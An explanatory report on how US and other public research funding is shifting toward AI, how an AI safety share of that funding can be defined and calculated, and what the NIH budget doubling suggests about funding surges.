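# How large shifts in public research funding toward AI affect the share going to safety

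## How public research money is divided and how a safety share is calculated

Public research funding pays for grants to researchers in universities and companies, and for work in governments' own laboratories and institutes. Part of it supports artificial intelligence (AI), and part of that supports making AI systems safe and testing them. Governments are now moving research money toward AI, some of it new and some taken from other sciences. How much of it reaches safety work depends on choices that officials, legislators and reviewers make at several points, often without seeing a figure for safety spending.

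The United States has no central research budget. Each agency drafts its own, and the federal total is the sum of these budgets, as *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested about $181.4 billion, with 62% for the Department of Defense, 15% for the National Institutes of Health and only 2% for the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF is still the agency to follow here because it is the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science and mathematics, according to *The National Science Foundation* (Harris, 2021), and because outsiders can trace its money almost from start to finish.

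### From request to award

NSF money for AI research at universities begins as a budget request. NSF's staff draft a budget, its governing board approves it, the White House budget office revises it, and the president sends it to Congress. The American Institute of Physics's *Federal Science Budget Tracker* places that last step in February, for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October, but NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is dated 3 April. In it the agency asked for $3,963 million in discretionary money, the kind Congress votes each year, and put $655 million under the heading of AI. That heading specifies a purpose only broadly. It covers research, education, computing infrastructure, data sets and test beds, and the paragraph that announces the sum gives no figure for safety.

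Congress then passes an appropriation, a law giving an agency authority to spend a stated sum. Congress need not follow the president's request, and for 2026 it gave NSF 124% more than he had asked for. The law sets sums for large accounts, and a single account funds most of NSF's research. Legislators give more detailed instructions in report language, which appears in the committee documents that accompany the law. Whether those instructions are legally binding is a separate question. The physicists' tracker takes its programme figures from all these documents and leaves a cell blank where the report specifies no sum.

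The agency's spending plan divides the money that Congress has not allocated in detail. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programmes by 20% to 30% or more, although its overall budget fell by just 3% that year. NSF did not explain the cuts publicly, but unnamed people inside and outside the agency suspected that it wanted to free money for a new $1.5 billion technology initiative. If they were right, officials redirected a good deal of money after Congress had appropriated it.

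The agency then issues a call for proposals, known in the US as a notice of funding opportunity. Each notice describes the programme and sets out the criteria for judging applications, the restrictions on spending and the rules on who may apply (Bateyko and Levy, 2025, *One Bad NOFO?*). An agency can use the notice to specify a safety purpose precisely, by inviting work on one problem, awarding points for it, or creating a set-aside, which is money reserved for that purpose within the larger programme. This is nearly its last chance to do so, because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. The US housing department ran into this limit after public housing officials used grant-funded security cameras, some with facial recognition, to watch their tenants. The grant had not forbidden this, so the officials had broken no rule.

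Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 notices that civilian agencies posted between 2009 and 2024. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, and only nine grant programmes with criteria or conditions specific to AI. Those conditions mostly concern how grantees use AI, so the figure of nine doesn't measure how many programmes called for safety research. It does suggest that agencies seldom attach AI-specific criteria or conditions to their grants.

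Calls also vary in breadth, and a broader call leaves more of the choice of subject to the people who select the winning proposals. In August 2026 NSF released twelve notices worth over $1.5 billion in total, an average of more than $125 million each. Its biology directorate plans to issue fewer and broader calls, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

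Those people are chiefly NSF's programme officers, who are specialists in their subjects. An officer recruits outside reviewers, reads their reviews and recommends an award, and in many cases a division director makes the final scientific decision. According to Harris, NSF made about 12,200 awards in 2020, a success rate of 28%. Officers have since gained more discretion. In a staff memorandum, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two and let officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. A newer check comes from the White House's order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which requires a senior appointee in each agency to create a process for reviewing new funding calls and grants against the agency's priorities and the national interest.

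The National Science Board (2026), which governs NSF, wants programme directors to have more power over the mix of awards. It also said the agency should better document how it builds that mix above the level of individual programmes. This matters for safety research because, unless someone has set money aside for it earlier in the budget process, its total funding is the sum of hundreds of separate recommendations.

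In Britain the Treasury sets departments' research budgets for several years at a time, and the science ministry then divides its budget among funding bodies, the largest of which is UK Research and Innovation. The European Union fixes the size and main headings of its research programme for seven years, and the European Commission chooses the topics in shorter work programmes that it agrees with member states.

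### What counts as safety research

Narrowly defined, AI safety research is work on making AI systems pursue intended aims (alignment) and on testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour (evaluation). Officials more often use a broader category, trustworthy AI, which adds robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. A system is robust if it keeps working in conditions unlike those of its training, and interpretable if people can find out why it produced a given output.

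*Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NSF computer science grants, has the most useful rules for sorting grants into the broad category. Its analysts read the title and abstract of each grant in a sample and assigned it a main research direction, plus a second or third if it seemed to have several aims. Three projects show how much the two definitions differ.

Suppose a team wants an image classifier to handle unusual pictures. The federation gives almost exactly this project, training a vision model on patterns that hold up rather than spurious ones, as its example of "robustness/safety", so it counts as safety in the broad sense. It does not ordinarily count in the narrow sense, because the team is not examining what the system is trying to do or whether it can do something dangerous. Nearly all reliability engineering would become alignment if the narrow sense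 included this project on the grounds that a classifier that fails on unusual pictures is not pursuing its intended aim, and the narrow sense would then no longer identify a distinct kind of work.

A second team builds a method for detecting when a language model is deceiving its user. This is evaluation, which falls within the narrow sense. The broad sense also covers it, either as identifying failure modes, which the federation classifies under robustness and safety, or as interpretability if the method inspects the model's internals.

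A third team studies fairness in hiring software. This is trustworthy AI but not safety research in the narrow sense. Its place within the broad category depends on what the project does. The federation classifies a project under interpretability if it identifies which features of a résumé raise its score, and under fairness if it trains a racial or gender bias out of a model.

If these three grants are part of a portfolio of thirty equal-sized AI grants, and the other twenty-seven have nothing to do with safety, the safety share is 10% under the broad definition and 3.3% under the narrow one. How mixed projects are counted also changes the share. The federation's estimate rises from 10–15% a year to about 18% over the whole period when it includes grants with only a partial focus on trustworthiness.

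"AI research" is no easier to define. The federation counted a climatologist's grant for applying standard machine learning to rainfall data as an AI grant. Excluding such grants raises every safety share. NSF's AI total includes education and workforce training, and according to a footnote to its table of AI funding for 2026, the amounts may overlap with those for other topics.

### The share, and what more money does to it

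With both definitions fixed, the calculation is short:

safety share = public spending on safety research ÷ all public spending on AI research

This is an average over all the money. When AI funding grows, what matters is the marginal share, the fraction of each additional unit of AI money that goes to safety:

marginal share = increase in safety spending ÷ increase in AI spending

An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows how the two work. Its starting figures are close to real ones, because the federation put NSF's dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes at around $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for AI.

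| | Before | Increase | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Safety research | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Safety as a percentage of AI | 2.5% | 1.25% | about 1.9% |

Safety researchers have half as much money again as they had before. Their share has nevertheless dropped by a quarter, because only 1.25% of the new money went to them while they had 2.5% of the old. The general rule is

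new share = old share + (increase in AI spending ÷ new AI spending) × (marginal share − old share)

The first bracket is positive whenever AI funding grows, so safety's share rises only if the marginal share exceeds the old share. When funding doubles, the bracket equals one half, and the new share is midway between the old share and the marginal share. In this example, safety would have needed 20 of the additional 800 to keep its share at 2.5%. To reach 5%, it would have needed 60, or 7.5% of the additional funding, which is three times the old share.

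Conversely, if a government cut AI research funding from 800 to 600 and kept safety funding at 20, the safety share would rise to 3.3% without anybody doing more safety research.

AI can gain public research money in more than one way, and the usual terms don't clearly separate them. A funding surge is a rise in a field's public funding, over a few years, that is much faster than its earlier trend. Reallocation means moving money to one field from others while the total stays flat or falls. "Surge" describes how fast a field's funding grows, and "reallocation" describes where the money comes from, so the two can happen together. A surge can also be paid for entirely with new money, and reallocation can be too slow to count as a surge.

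Between 2024 and 2026, NSF reallocated money within a research account that stayed at $7,176.5 million, according to the science policy commentator Joel Widder (2026) in *IMHO*. The directorate for technology and innovation grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. The technology directorate's gain equals only about a third of that loss. The rest of the money they lost went largely to cross-disciplinary activities, mission support and polar programmes.

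The share formula treats an additional 800 for AI the same way whether the money is new or was moved from geology. But moving money can also reduce relevant work funded by other fields. NSF proposes to close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences in 2027. That directorate might well have funded a study of how employers use hiring software, and a safety share calculated from computer science grants alone would not reflect the loss.

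### Figures that do not belong in one fraction

The amount of money for a given year can change between the president's request and the final award, so a safety share is meaningful only if its numerator and denominator come from the same stage. Suppose an analyst divides the safety money in the president's request by the AI total that Congress later approved. For 2026, Congress approved more than twice what the president had requested for NSF. If the AI total had grown by the same proportion, the calculated share would be less than half of what the administration had planned, even though nobody had cut any funding.

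Multi-year pledges cause an error in the opposite direction. The technology initiative that Mervis described would give perhaps half a dozen laboratories up to $300 million each over six years, or up to $50 million a year each. An analyst who compared the full sum with one annual budget would overstate the yearly funding sixfold. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, while its senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Before including such a pledge in a fraction, an analyst needs to know how many years it covers, whether it repeats money already in agency budgets, and how much of it pays for research on AI rather than other research that uses AI.

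An appropriation also does not guarantee that a laboratory gets paid. Agencies "obligate" money when they commit it to a specific purpose, such as a grant, and NSF did this slowly in 2026. By mid-September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, it had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). NSF does not have to return this money immediately. Its research appropriations last two years, so money appropriated for 2026 may be awarded in 2027.

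The form of a grant also affects the calculated share. NSF now tells its officers to prefer standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the start, over continuing grants, which commit it in instalments. A five-year award of $1 million then counts as $1 million in its first year, when it might otherwise have counted as $200,000. Because safety totals are so small, a few such awards could visibly change the share even if the amount of research stayed the same.

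Even official totals for the same year can disagree. Congress funded 2025 at the 2024 level, yet the White House's estimate of 2025 research spending was 5% lower, and the Congressional Research Service could not determine why. The safety share is most reliable when both the safety figure and the total come from awards made by the same agencies in the same years. Award figures also take the longest to obtain, which is one reason people use requests and pledges instead.

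No version of the fraction measures the quality of research. The federation's analysts sorted grants by title and abstract, which record what researchers proposed to do. Relabelling, or describing existing or unrelated work in a favoured category's terms, raises the share without changing the work. Costs also differ, since a theorist may need little beyond a salary while a group that trains large models needs a lot of computing. In the invented example, the share would be about 1.9% whether the additional 10 million paid for two excellent alignment groups or a batch of relabelled projects.

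## Where the money for AI is coming from in the United States

American agencies are finding money for AI in several ways. The Defense Department appears to be adding money from a research budget that the administration wants to enlarge. In 2026, NSF moved money among its directorates while its research account stayed flat. For 2027, the administration has proposed cutting NSF's AI funding, but AI would receive a larger share of the agency's remaining budget.

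### A larger slice of a smaller budget

NSF planned to spend $965.18 million on AI in 2025. For 2027, it has requested $655.23 million, about a third less. AI's share of the agency's discretionary budget would still rise from about 11% to about 16.5%, because the rest of the budget would shrink faster.

| NSF discretionary money, $ million | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 965 | 655 | −32% |
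| Everything else | about 7,860 | 3,308 | −58% |
| Total | about 8,830 | 3,963 | −55% |
| AI as a percentage of the total | 10.9% | 16.5% | |

The 2025 total leaves out $234 million of emergency money for major construction projects. Zhang, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reported that President Trump cancelled this money. Including it would lower AI's 2025 share to 10.7%.

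NSF can therefore truthfully present AI as a rising priority while funding much less of it. If its dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes, which receive roughly $20 million a year, shrank in proportion to its total AI funding, they would lose more than $6 million a year. Safety's share of AI funding would stay the same, and its share of NSF's whole budget would rise.

The administration's 2027 budget is a request, and Congress has already rejected a nearly identical one. The administration sought $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, a cut of 56.9% by the Congressional Research Service's (2026) calculation, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027, the administration proposes $3.409 billion for NSF's main research account (White House, *National Science Foundation*, 2026), less than half of what Congress provided for it in 2026. The account would also have to cover science education.

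Congress had made little public progress on the 2027 spending bills by late July, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). In September, Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, expected the appropriators' next decisions in December and judged that the appropriations committees had never stopped defending the agency. Congress therefore seems more likely to refuse again than to approve a cut of this size. A refusal would restore NSF's total but would not determine how much goes to AI, because Congress mostly leaves it to NSF to divide the research account.

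### Whose $5 billion?

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department is building a shared platform of data, supercomputers and AI tools, and agencies pay for research that uses them. At first the mission had no defined budget. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the president directed agencies to draw in private companies "subject to available appropriations" (quoted in Lockwood).

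Accounts conflict about the $5 billion that arrived in July 2026. Skinner (2026) described 278 Energy Department awards "sharing up to $5 billion". The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* also combined the two figures, saying that federal agencies were pledging the money and the 278 projects were receiving it.

The 278 winners of the Energy Department's call for proposals did not share the full $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the sum as total "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, which include data sets and research facilities as well as awards. The call for proposals was far smaller. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) lists awards of $500,000 to $750,000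 for nine-month projects and $6 million to $15 million for three-year ones. If all 278 winners had received the $15 million maximum, they would have shared $4.2 billion.

They received much less than that. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, put the Department of Energy's own money for the awards at over $250 million, according to AIP. That makes the average award about $1 million. One project did get $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum. That project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The department warned in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) that selection does not commit it to pay, and that it may still withdraw.

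Several agencies put figures on their contributions that week:

| Agency | Announced contribution | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | over $1.5 billion | over $200 million in 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| NSF | about $580 million | $400 million of it over four years |
| Energy | over $250 million | up to three years |
| NASA | over $100 million | "the next few years" |

These total about $2.4 billion, roughly half of the headline figure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also joined, with a programme on six biomedical challenges, but Skinner gives no sum for it. Companies and other partners promised a further $800 million or more in non-federal support. Some of this is computing credits and access to AI models, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

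The $5 billion is not an annual budget. The White House gave no period for it, and the agencies' figures cover periods of one to four years. The White House also did not describe the money as new. Kovac reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee it would be drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. NSF had already listed the Genesis Mission in April among the things its 2027 request would pay for. More than half of the itemised $2.4 billion is Defense Department money for 2027, which Congress had not yet appropriated when the department announced it.

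That department is also the most likely to fund AI with new money rather than money moved from other research. Under the 2026 request, it was the only one of the five main research agencies whose research funding would rise, by $21.0 billion or 23%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its planned Genesis spending rises more than sixfold in a year. One project, a computing centre for biosecurity, goes from $30 million to $150 million. Growth on that scale would let the department pay for AI without closing many other programmes, though it has not said it will do this.

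NSF has less room in its budget. Its largest Genesis item is a network of 20 automated laboratories that researchers can program remotely, at an average of $100 million a year. According to *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, the agency also issued a letter encouraging researchers to "align proposals to existing NSF programs" with the mission's goals. Such a letter can move research toward AI without moving any money between budget lines. It also gives researchers a reason to relabel their work, since a microbiologist can satisfy it by adding a paragraph on machine learning to a half-written proposal.

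### Looking for safety in the Genesis Mission

The White House listed 18 challenges for the mission. They include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials, telescope data and the design of nuclear weapon components. None concerns alignment or testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. The closest is a project that will use AI to detect suspicious pathogens. It might help if somebody misused an AI model to make a pathogen, but nobody in the project is assigned to find out whether a model could help them do that.

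The National Institute of Standards and Technology takes part in the Genesis mission and houses the federal centre that tests AI models, which has its own budget. But the institute's director described its contribution to the mission as applying AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity.

Judging by their headings, the awards look similar. When the Energy Department announced them, it highlighted nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) covers seven projects that the laboratory leads, in microelectronics, nuclear and high energy physics, computational science and atmospheric science. The department did not advertise AI safety as a theme when it announced either the call or the winners. A few of the 278 projects may well test how far scientists can trust a model's output,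 which would count as trustworthy AI, and "computational science" is broad enough to include one.

NSF's 2027 request uses the word "evaluation" in a plan for AI test beds, where it means trying out AI products in realistic conditions so that researchers can get them to market. Some of that work would make products more reliable, so it could count as safety under the broad definition. It would count under the narrow definition only if somebody used the test beds to look for dangerous abilities.

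How much Genesis lowers the safety share depends on whether it counts as AI research. Most of the mission would count under the Federation of American Scientists' rule, which includes applied machine learning. If the automated laboratories added $100 million a year to an AI total of about $800 million, and none of it went to safety, the share for NSF's dedicated programmes would fall from 2.5% to 2.2%. An analyst who counted only research on AI itself would leave the laboratories out and report no change. Neither definition is wrong, but they can give very different shares when a government puts its new money into AI for science.

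### Who paid inside NSF

NSF's technology directorate was supposed to be funded with additional money, but it gained while the agency's other research directorates shrank. In 2022 Congress authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, including $20 billion for the new directorate. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, and for 2026 Congress appropriated about half of the authorised amount. In 2023 NSF's budget grew by roughly $1 billion. The technology directorate received about half of that increase and the older directorates got small rises, but by 2026 the budget was no longer growing.

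All six older directorates lost more than the 5% that Congress had told NSF to treat as the limit, but the losses were uneven. Widder calculated that the social sciences lost 40% between 2024 and 2026, biology 27%, geosciences outside the polar programme 22% and engineering 17%. Computing, also one of the six, is where a university researcher would normally seek money for work on robustness or interpretability, and its grants supply most of the evidence on NSF's safety research.

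This is only partly a transfer to AI. The technology directorate also funds regional development and business partnerships, and by law 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. Its share of NSF's research account has more than doubled since 2021, from under 6% to nearly 13%, but that growth reflects the government's interest in applied technology more than its interest in AI alone.

Program managers in the directorates learned of the cuts late. On 18 June, five months after Congress had approved the budget, the head of one unit in mathematics and physical sciences told staff that their budget for the year was down by 30%, from about $260 million in 2025. In the memo, which *Science* obtained, the unit head also told them to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue and wrote, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs," meaning the researchers who lead grants. van Deelen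 (2026) reported comparable cuts in many other units, including $200 million in biology. Unnamed sources described cuts of 60% to each of three core programmes in geosciences, which would be more serious, but the evidence for them is weaker.

### X-Labs and the money NSF did not spend

In May 2026, NSF announced X-Labs, a $1.5 billion technology initiative. It pays independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as they reach agreed milestones, under contracts not covered by the rules for ordinary grants. The 2026 budget contained no money for it. NSF had described a very similar programme called Tech Labs in its 2027 budget request, and van Deelen reported that officials then expanded the programme and brought its launch forward.

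In September NSF added three topics: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". A team working on AI for physical systems might study how to stop a robot failing in unfamiliar surroundings, which is safety in the broad sense. NSF has not named a topic on alignment or evaluation, which is a pity because the format would suit an evaluation laboratory rather well. Testing large models takes full-time engineers and a lot of computing, and a professor with two doctoral students can seldom provide either.

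NSF continued to make awards slowly through the end of the fiscal year. By then it had committed $6.4 billion in research funds, 23% less than in 2025, according to figures from the monitoring group Grant Witness in AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). The number of awards fell further, from 10,937 two years earlier to 6,218. NIH, by contrast, spent its whole budget for outside research.

Estimates of how much NSF withheld vary. The *New York Times* put the figure at $1.4 billion, while the White House budget office expected in August that $1.7 billion of research money would carry over into 2027, according to *Research and Related Activities*, OpenOMB's copy of the document that releases the funds to NSF. Applicants did not receive the withheld money in 2026, but research has not necessarily lost it for good. A separate budget office document, also on OpenOMB, shows that officials raised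 transfers out of the 2026 research account from $498 million to $700 million, nearly a tenth of the account. It includes no reason for the increase.

NSF's reasons for holding back the money are much less certain than the amounts. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted it for X-Labs, while *Nature* reported that about $1 billion was intended for a White House initiative called Grand Research Challenges. Mike England, an NSF spokesman, gave the only on-the-record explanation, telling the *New York Times* that the agency had carried over funds for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". His statement confirms that NSF held money back on purpose but does not specify which initiatives will get it.

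Six X-Labs at the maximum of $50 million each would cost $300 million a year, close to the $283 million that the technology directorate gained. This is consistent with the sources' suspicion but does not prove it. X-Labs would need close to $1.4 billion at once only if NSF committed several years of payments in advance, and a programme that pays by milestone has little reason to do that. The money is probably intended for more than one initiative. It is not known how much of it will go to AI, or whether any will go to safety.

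### The administration's case and its critics

Kratsios argues that American research depends too heavily on established institutions. In a report that AIP summarised, he wrote that the federal government should redesign its funding because of AI, foreign competition and large private investment, and give more support to individual scientists, start-ups and independent organisations such as X-Labs. When asked in Congress about NSF's delayed grants, he said he did not know the details but that the agency had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. He also saw a "real decline" in proposals for groundbreaking work.

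Brian Stone, who is running NSF in the absence of a director, makes a narrower argument in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He writes that some scientific goals need full-time teams with engineers and close management, and that university laboratories are not built for that. He promises that the new organisations will complement universities, not replace them. He cites the $1.5 billion of calls for discovery research that NSF issued in August as evidence of its commitment to basic science.

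Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, said in response to the June cuts that discovery research is NSF's mission and also the source of any new technology. She told Mervis that the change of direction showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done". Scott Delaney of Grant Witness was more concerned about the delay. He told Quinn that fewer grants mean "fewer scientists doing less science", whatever NSF later does with the money.

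The critics have the stronger argument on cost. All six of the older directorates lost funding, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's promise that X-Labs would complement universities. NSF issued his August calls six weeks before the fiscal year ended, too late for most awards to come out of that year's spending. If the carried-over money pays for those awards, the basic sciences will get back some of what they lost, a year late. X-Labs is too new to have produced any evidence on whether independent teams do better research than universities.

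## What the doubling of the NIH budget did to laboratories and careers

NSF's turn toward technology is too recent to show what a sudden change in funding does to scientists over a career. The doubling of the NIH budget is much better documented. The budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Supporters in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. The economists Freeman and Van Reenen later studied the episode in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) as a warning for physics and engineering, which hoped for a doubling of their own.

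During the doubling, the NIH budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research, which rose faster. That was still a large increase, since the budget had grown by only 40% in real terms over the whole previous decade.

### The boom and the squeeze

NIH's most important award is the R01, which typically lasts four or five years and lets a scientist run a laboratory. During the doubling, NIH made more and larger grants. The average new R01 rose 59%, from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. NIH's budget FAQ (2006) gives yearly figures for research project grants, which include the R01. The last two rows of the table, on scientists seeking their first R01, come from Freeman and Van Reenen.

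| | 1998 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 19,744 | 26,583 | 31,791 |
| Applications | 24,151 | 34,710 | 43,069 |
| Awards | 7,518 | 10,393 | 9,599 |
| Success rate | 31.1% | 29.9% | 22.3% |
| First R01 awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,475 |
| Success rate for first R01s | 22.7% | 20.5% | 15.8% |

NIH made 38% more awards in 2003 than in 1998, but it received 44% more applications, so each application was slightly less likely to succeed.

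Universities had expanded to compete for the money. In *NIH in the Post Doubling Era* (2006), Elias Zerhouni, then the director of NIH, cited a projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges that $15 billion would go to new research buildings between 1998 and 2007, compared with $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997. Universities borrowed to pay for part of the expansion. According to Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2024), they also hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning salaries that depend on grants. The number of postdocs in biology, who have doctorates but work in somebody else's laboratory, grew by 18%. Much of that growth came from scientists born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad.

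After the doubling, NIH's budget rose by 3% in 2004, by 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years, when it fell after inflation. Growth slowed just as the new buildings were opening and the new scientists were ready to apply for grants. Between 2003 and 2005, the success rate for applications fell by 7.6 percentage points. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the drop in awards would have lowered the rate by only 2.3 points, so about 70% of the fall came from the extra applications.

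In 2006 NIH made 1,384 first R01 awards, fewer than in 1998, although its budget had doubled. Established scientists also won slightly fewer awards than before the doubling.

It seems odd that scientists apply more when their chances get worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain it with a small model in which each scientist wants one grant and may submit up to two proposals. If a grant is worth *V*, a proposal costs *c* to write, and each proposal succeeds with probability *p*, then a second proposal is worth writing when

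*p*(1 − *p*)*V* > *c*

The second proposal matters only if the first fails, which is why 1 − *p* appears. Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of writing a proposal. A star with a 90% chance writes one proposal, because a second would add only 9% of the grant's value and take effort worth 10%. If the agency cuts awards and the star's chance drops to 70%, the second adds 21% and becomes worth writing. The data fit this account. Scientists submitted 1.7 proposals for each new R01 they won in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and the share of original proposals that succeeded on the first attempt fell from 17.0% to 8.4%. Scientists spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review their colleagues' proposals.

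The squeeze most hurt people who had trained during the boom. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. There were more postdocs in the 2000s, and Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20% to 30% of them to find positions in academic research. NIH's own laboratories also lost 9% of their lead scientists.

Most of the rise in the age at which scientists win their first R01 cannot be due to the doubling, though the doubling is sometimes blamed for it. The average age was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005, and the extra money came over only five years. Freeman and Van Reenen criticise NIH for missing a chance to reverse the trend. Once the squeeze had begun, NIH started a programme to help 150 to 200 postdocs a year move into independent posts, but more than 8,000 scientists applied for a first R01 in 2006.

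The doubling changed the mix of research much less than the amount. Basic research received 54% of NIH's budget in 1998 and just over 55% in 2006, according to Zerhouni. NIH did direct more of the money to subjects it chose, through calls that name a purpose and set money aside for it. Such calls accounted for 11.5% of spending on research project grants in 1998 and 15.8% in 2003, according to NIH's tables. This means about 21% of the additional project money went through them, though some of the increase only restored earlier practice, since their share had been 14.0% in 1995. If AI agencies behave in the same way, a surge will leave safety with roughly the share it had before, unless somebody deliberately directs the new money.

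### Money already promised

An agency that pays its grants in yearly instalments has already committed most of next year's budget. These commitments delay the effects of a funding surge and make its end more abrupt, as a simple model shows.

Suppose an agency spends its whole budget on four-year grants, paid in equal yearly instalments. With a steady budget of 100, it owes 75 each year to grants from the previous three years and has 25 for new ones. The budget then grows by 20 a year for five years and stays at 200.

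| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | Left for new grants | Share already committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75.0% |
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 140 | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 45 | 71.9% |
| 4 | 180 | 135 | 45 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | 65 | 67.5% |
| 6 | 200 | 155 | 45 | 77.5% |
| 7 | 200 | 155 | 45 | 77.5% |
| 8 | 200 | 155 | 45 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 200 | 135 | 65 | 67.5% |

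The agency funds new grants with money freed when old grants end and with any increase in its budget. In year 5 it has 45 from the large batch of grants it made in year 1, plus 20 of new money. In year 6 it has only the 45, so new applicants find 31% less money than a year earlier, even though nobody has cut the budget.

Zerhouni wrote that in 2006 more than 80% of NIH's budget was committed to existing projects, and that the only money for new grants came from projects that had started before the budget peaked.

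Commitments alone don't explain how far success rates fell, because in year 6 the agency still has 80% more for new grants than it had at the start. But the average NIH project grant was about 40% larger in 2006 than in 1998, so 80% more money would pay for only 29% more grants. Applications had also risen by about 90%. Together, these changes would lower the success rate from 31% to 21%. The actual rate in 2006 was about 20%, though the model is so simple that the close match may be partly luck.

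NIH cut the instalments on existing grants by 2.35% that year to free some money. In the model, the same cut in year 6 would save 3.6 and raise the money for new grants by 8%. This helps newcomers but hurts laboratories that had already hired people based on the original sum.

The model also predicts some relief when the large batch from year 5 ends. NIH made 3,961 new R01 awards in 2007, up from 3,612 in 2006. But it was also reducing funding for existing grants again, so the cycle may not explain the whole increase.

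Timing matters a great deal for safety research. If this agency funded only AI and had no safety programme, giving safety 5% of the budget at once would take 6 of the 45 available for new grants, or 13%, in year 1. In year 6 it would take 10 of the 45, or 22%, when every other AI researcher was also short of money.

An agency avoids this backlog of commitments if it sets aside the full cost of each grant at the start, an approach NSF now tells its officers to prefer. But a surge in funding would still lead universities to hire people who need to apply for another grant when their first one ends.

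### How scarce researchers raise the price of research

Some of the money in a funding surge pays for the same work at a higher price. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explained that if people are the only cost, spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average pay. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, and the government raises spending from $100 million to $120 million. If nobody new can join the field, each researcher earns $120,000 and the amount of research stays the same.

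In practice some people do join, but training takes years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, estimated how much this matters by relating federal research spending to the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Much federal research money went to defence in that period, and pay rose for physicists and for aeronautical and electrical engineers. It did not rise in the same way for civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups of engineers.

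Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, the government would get 67 to 77 units of additional research where such an estimate predicts 100. The *Forbes ASAP* column reported that most of the money had gone into higher salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary says only "a significant fraction".

Goolsbee also argued that government money crowds out private research, because companies without federal support must pay the higher salaries too. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey of 35 years of econometric studies, found mixed results overall on whether this crowding out occurs. Sampat reports in *Taking Stock* that at least one study of NIH funding and drug company research between 1981 and 1997 found that the two tended to rise together.

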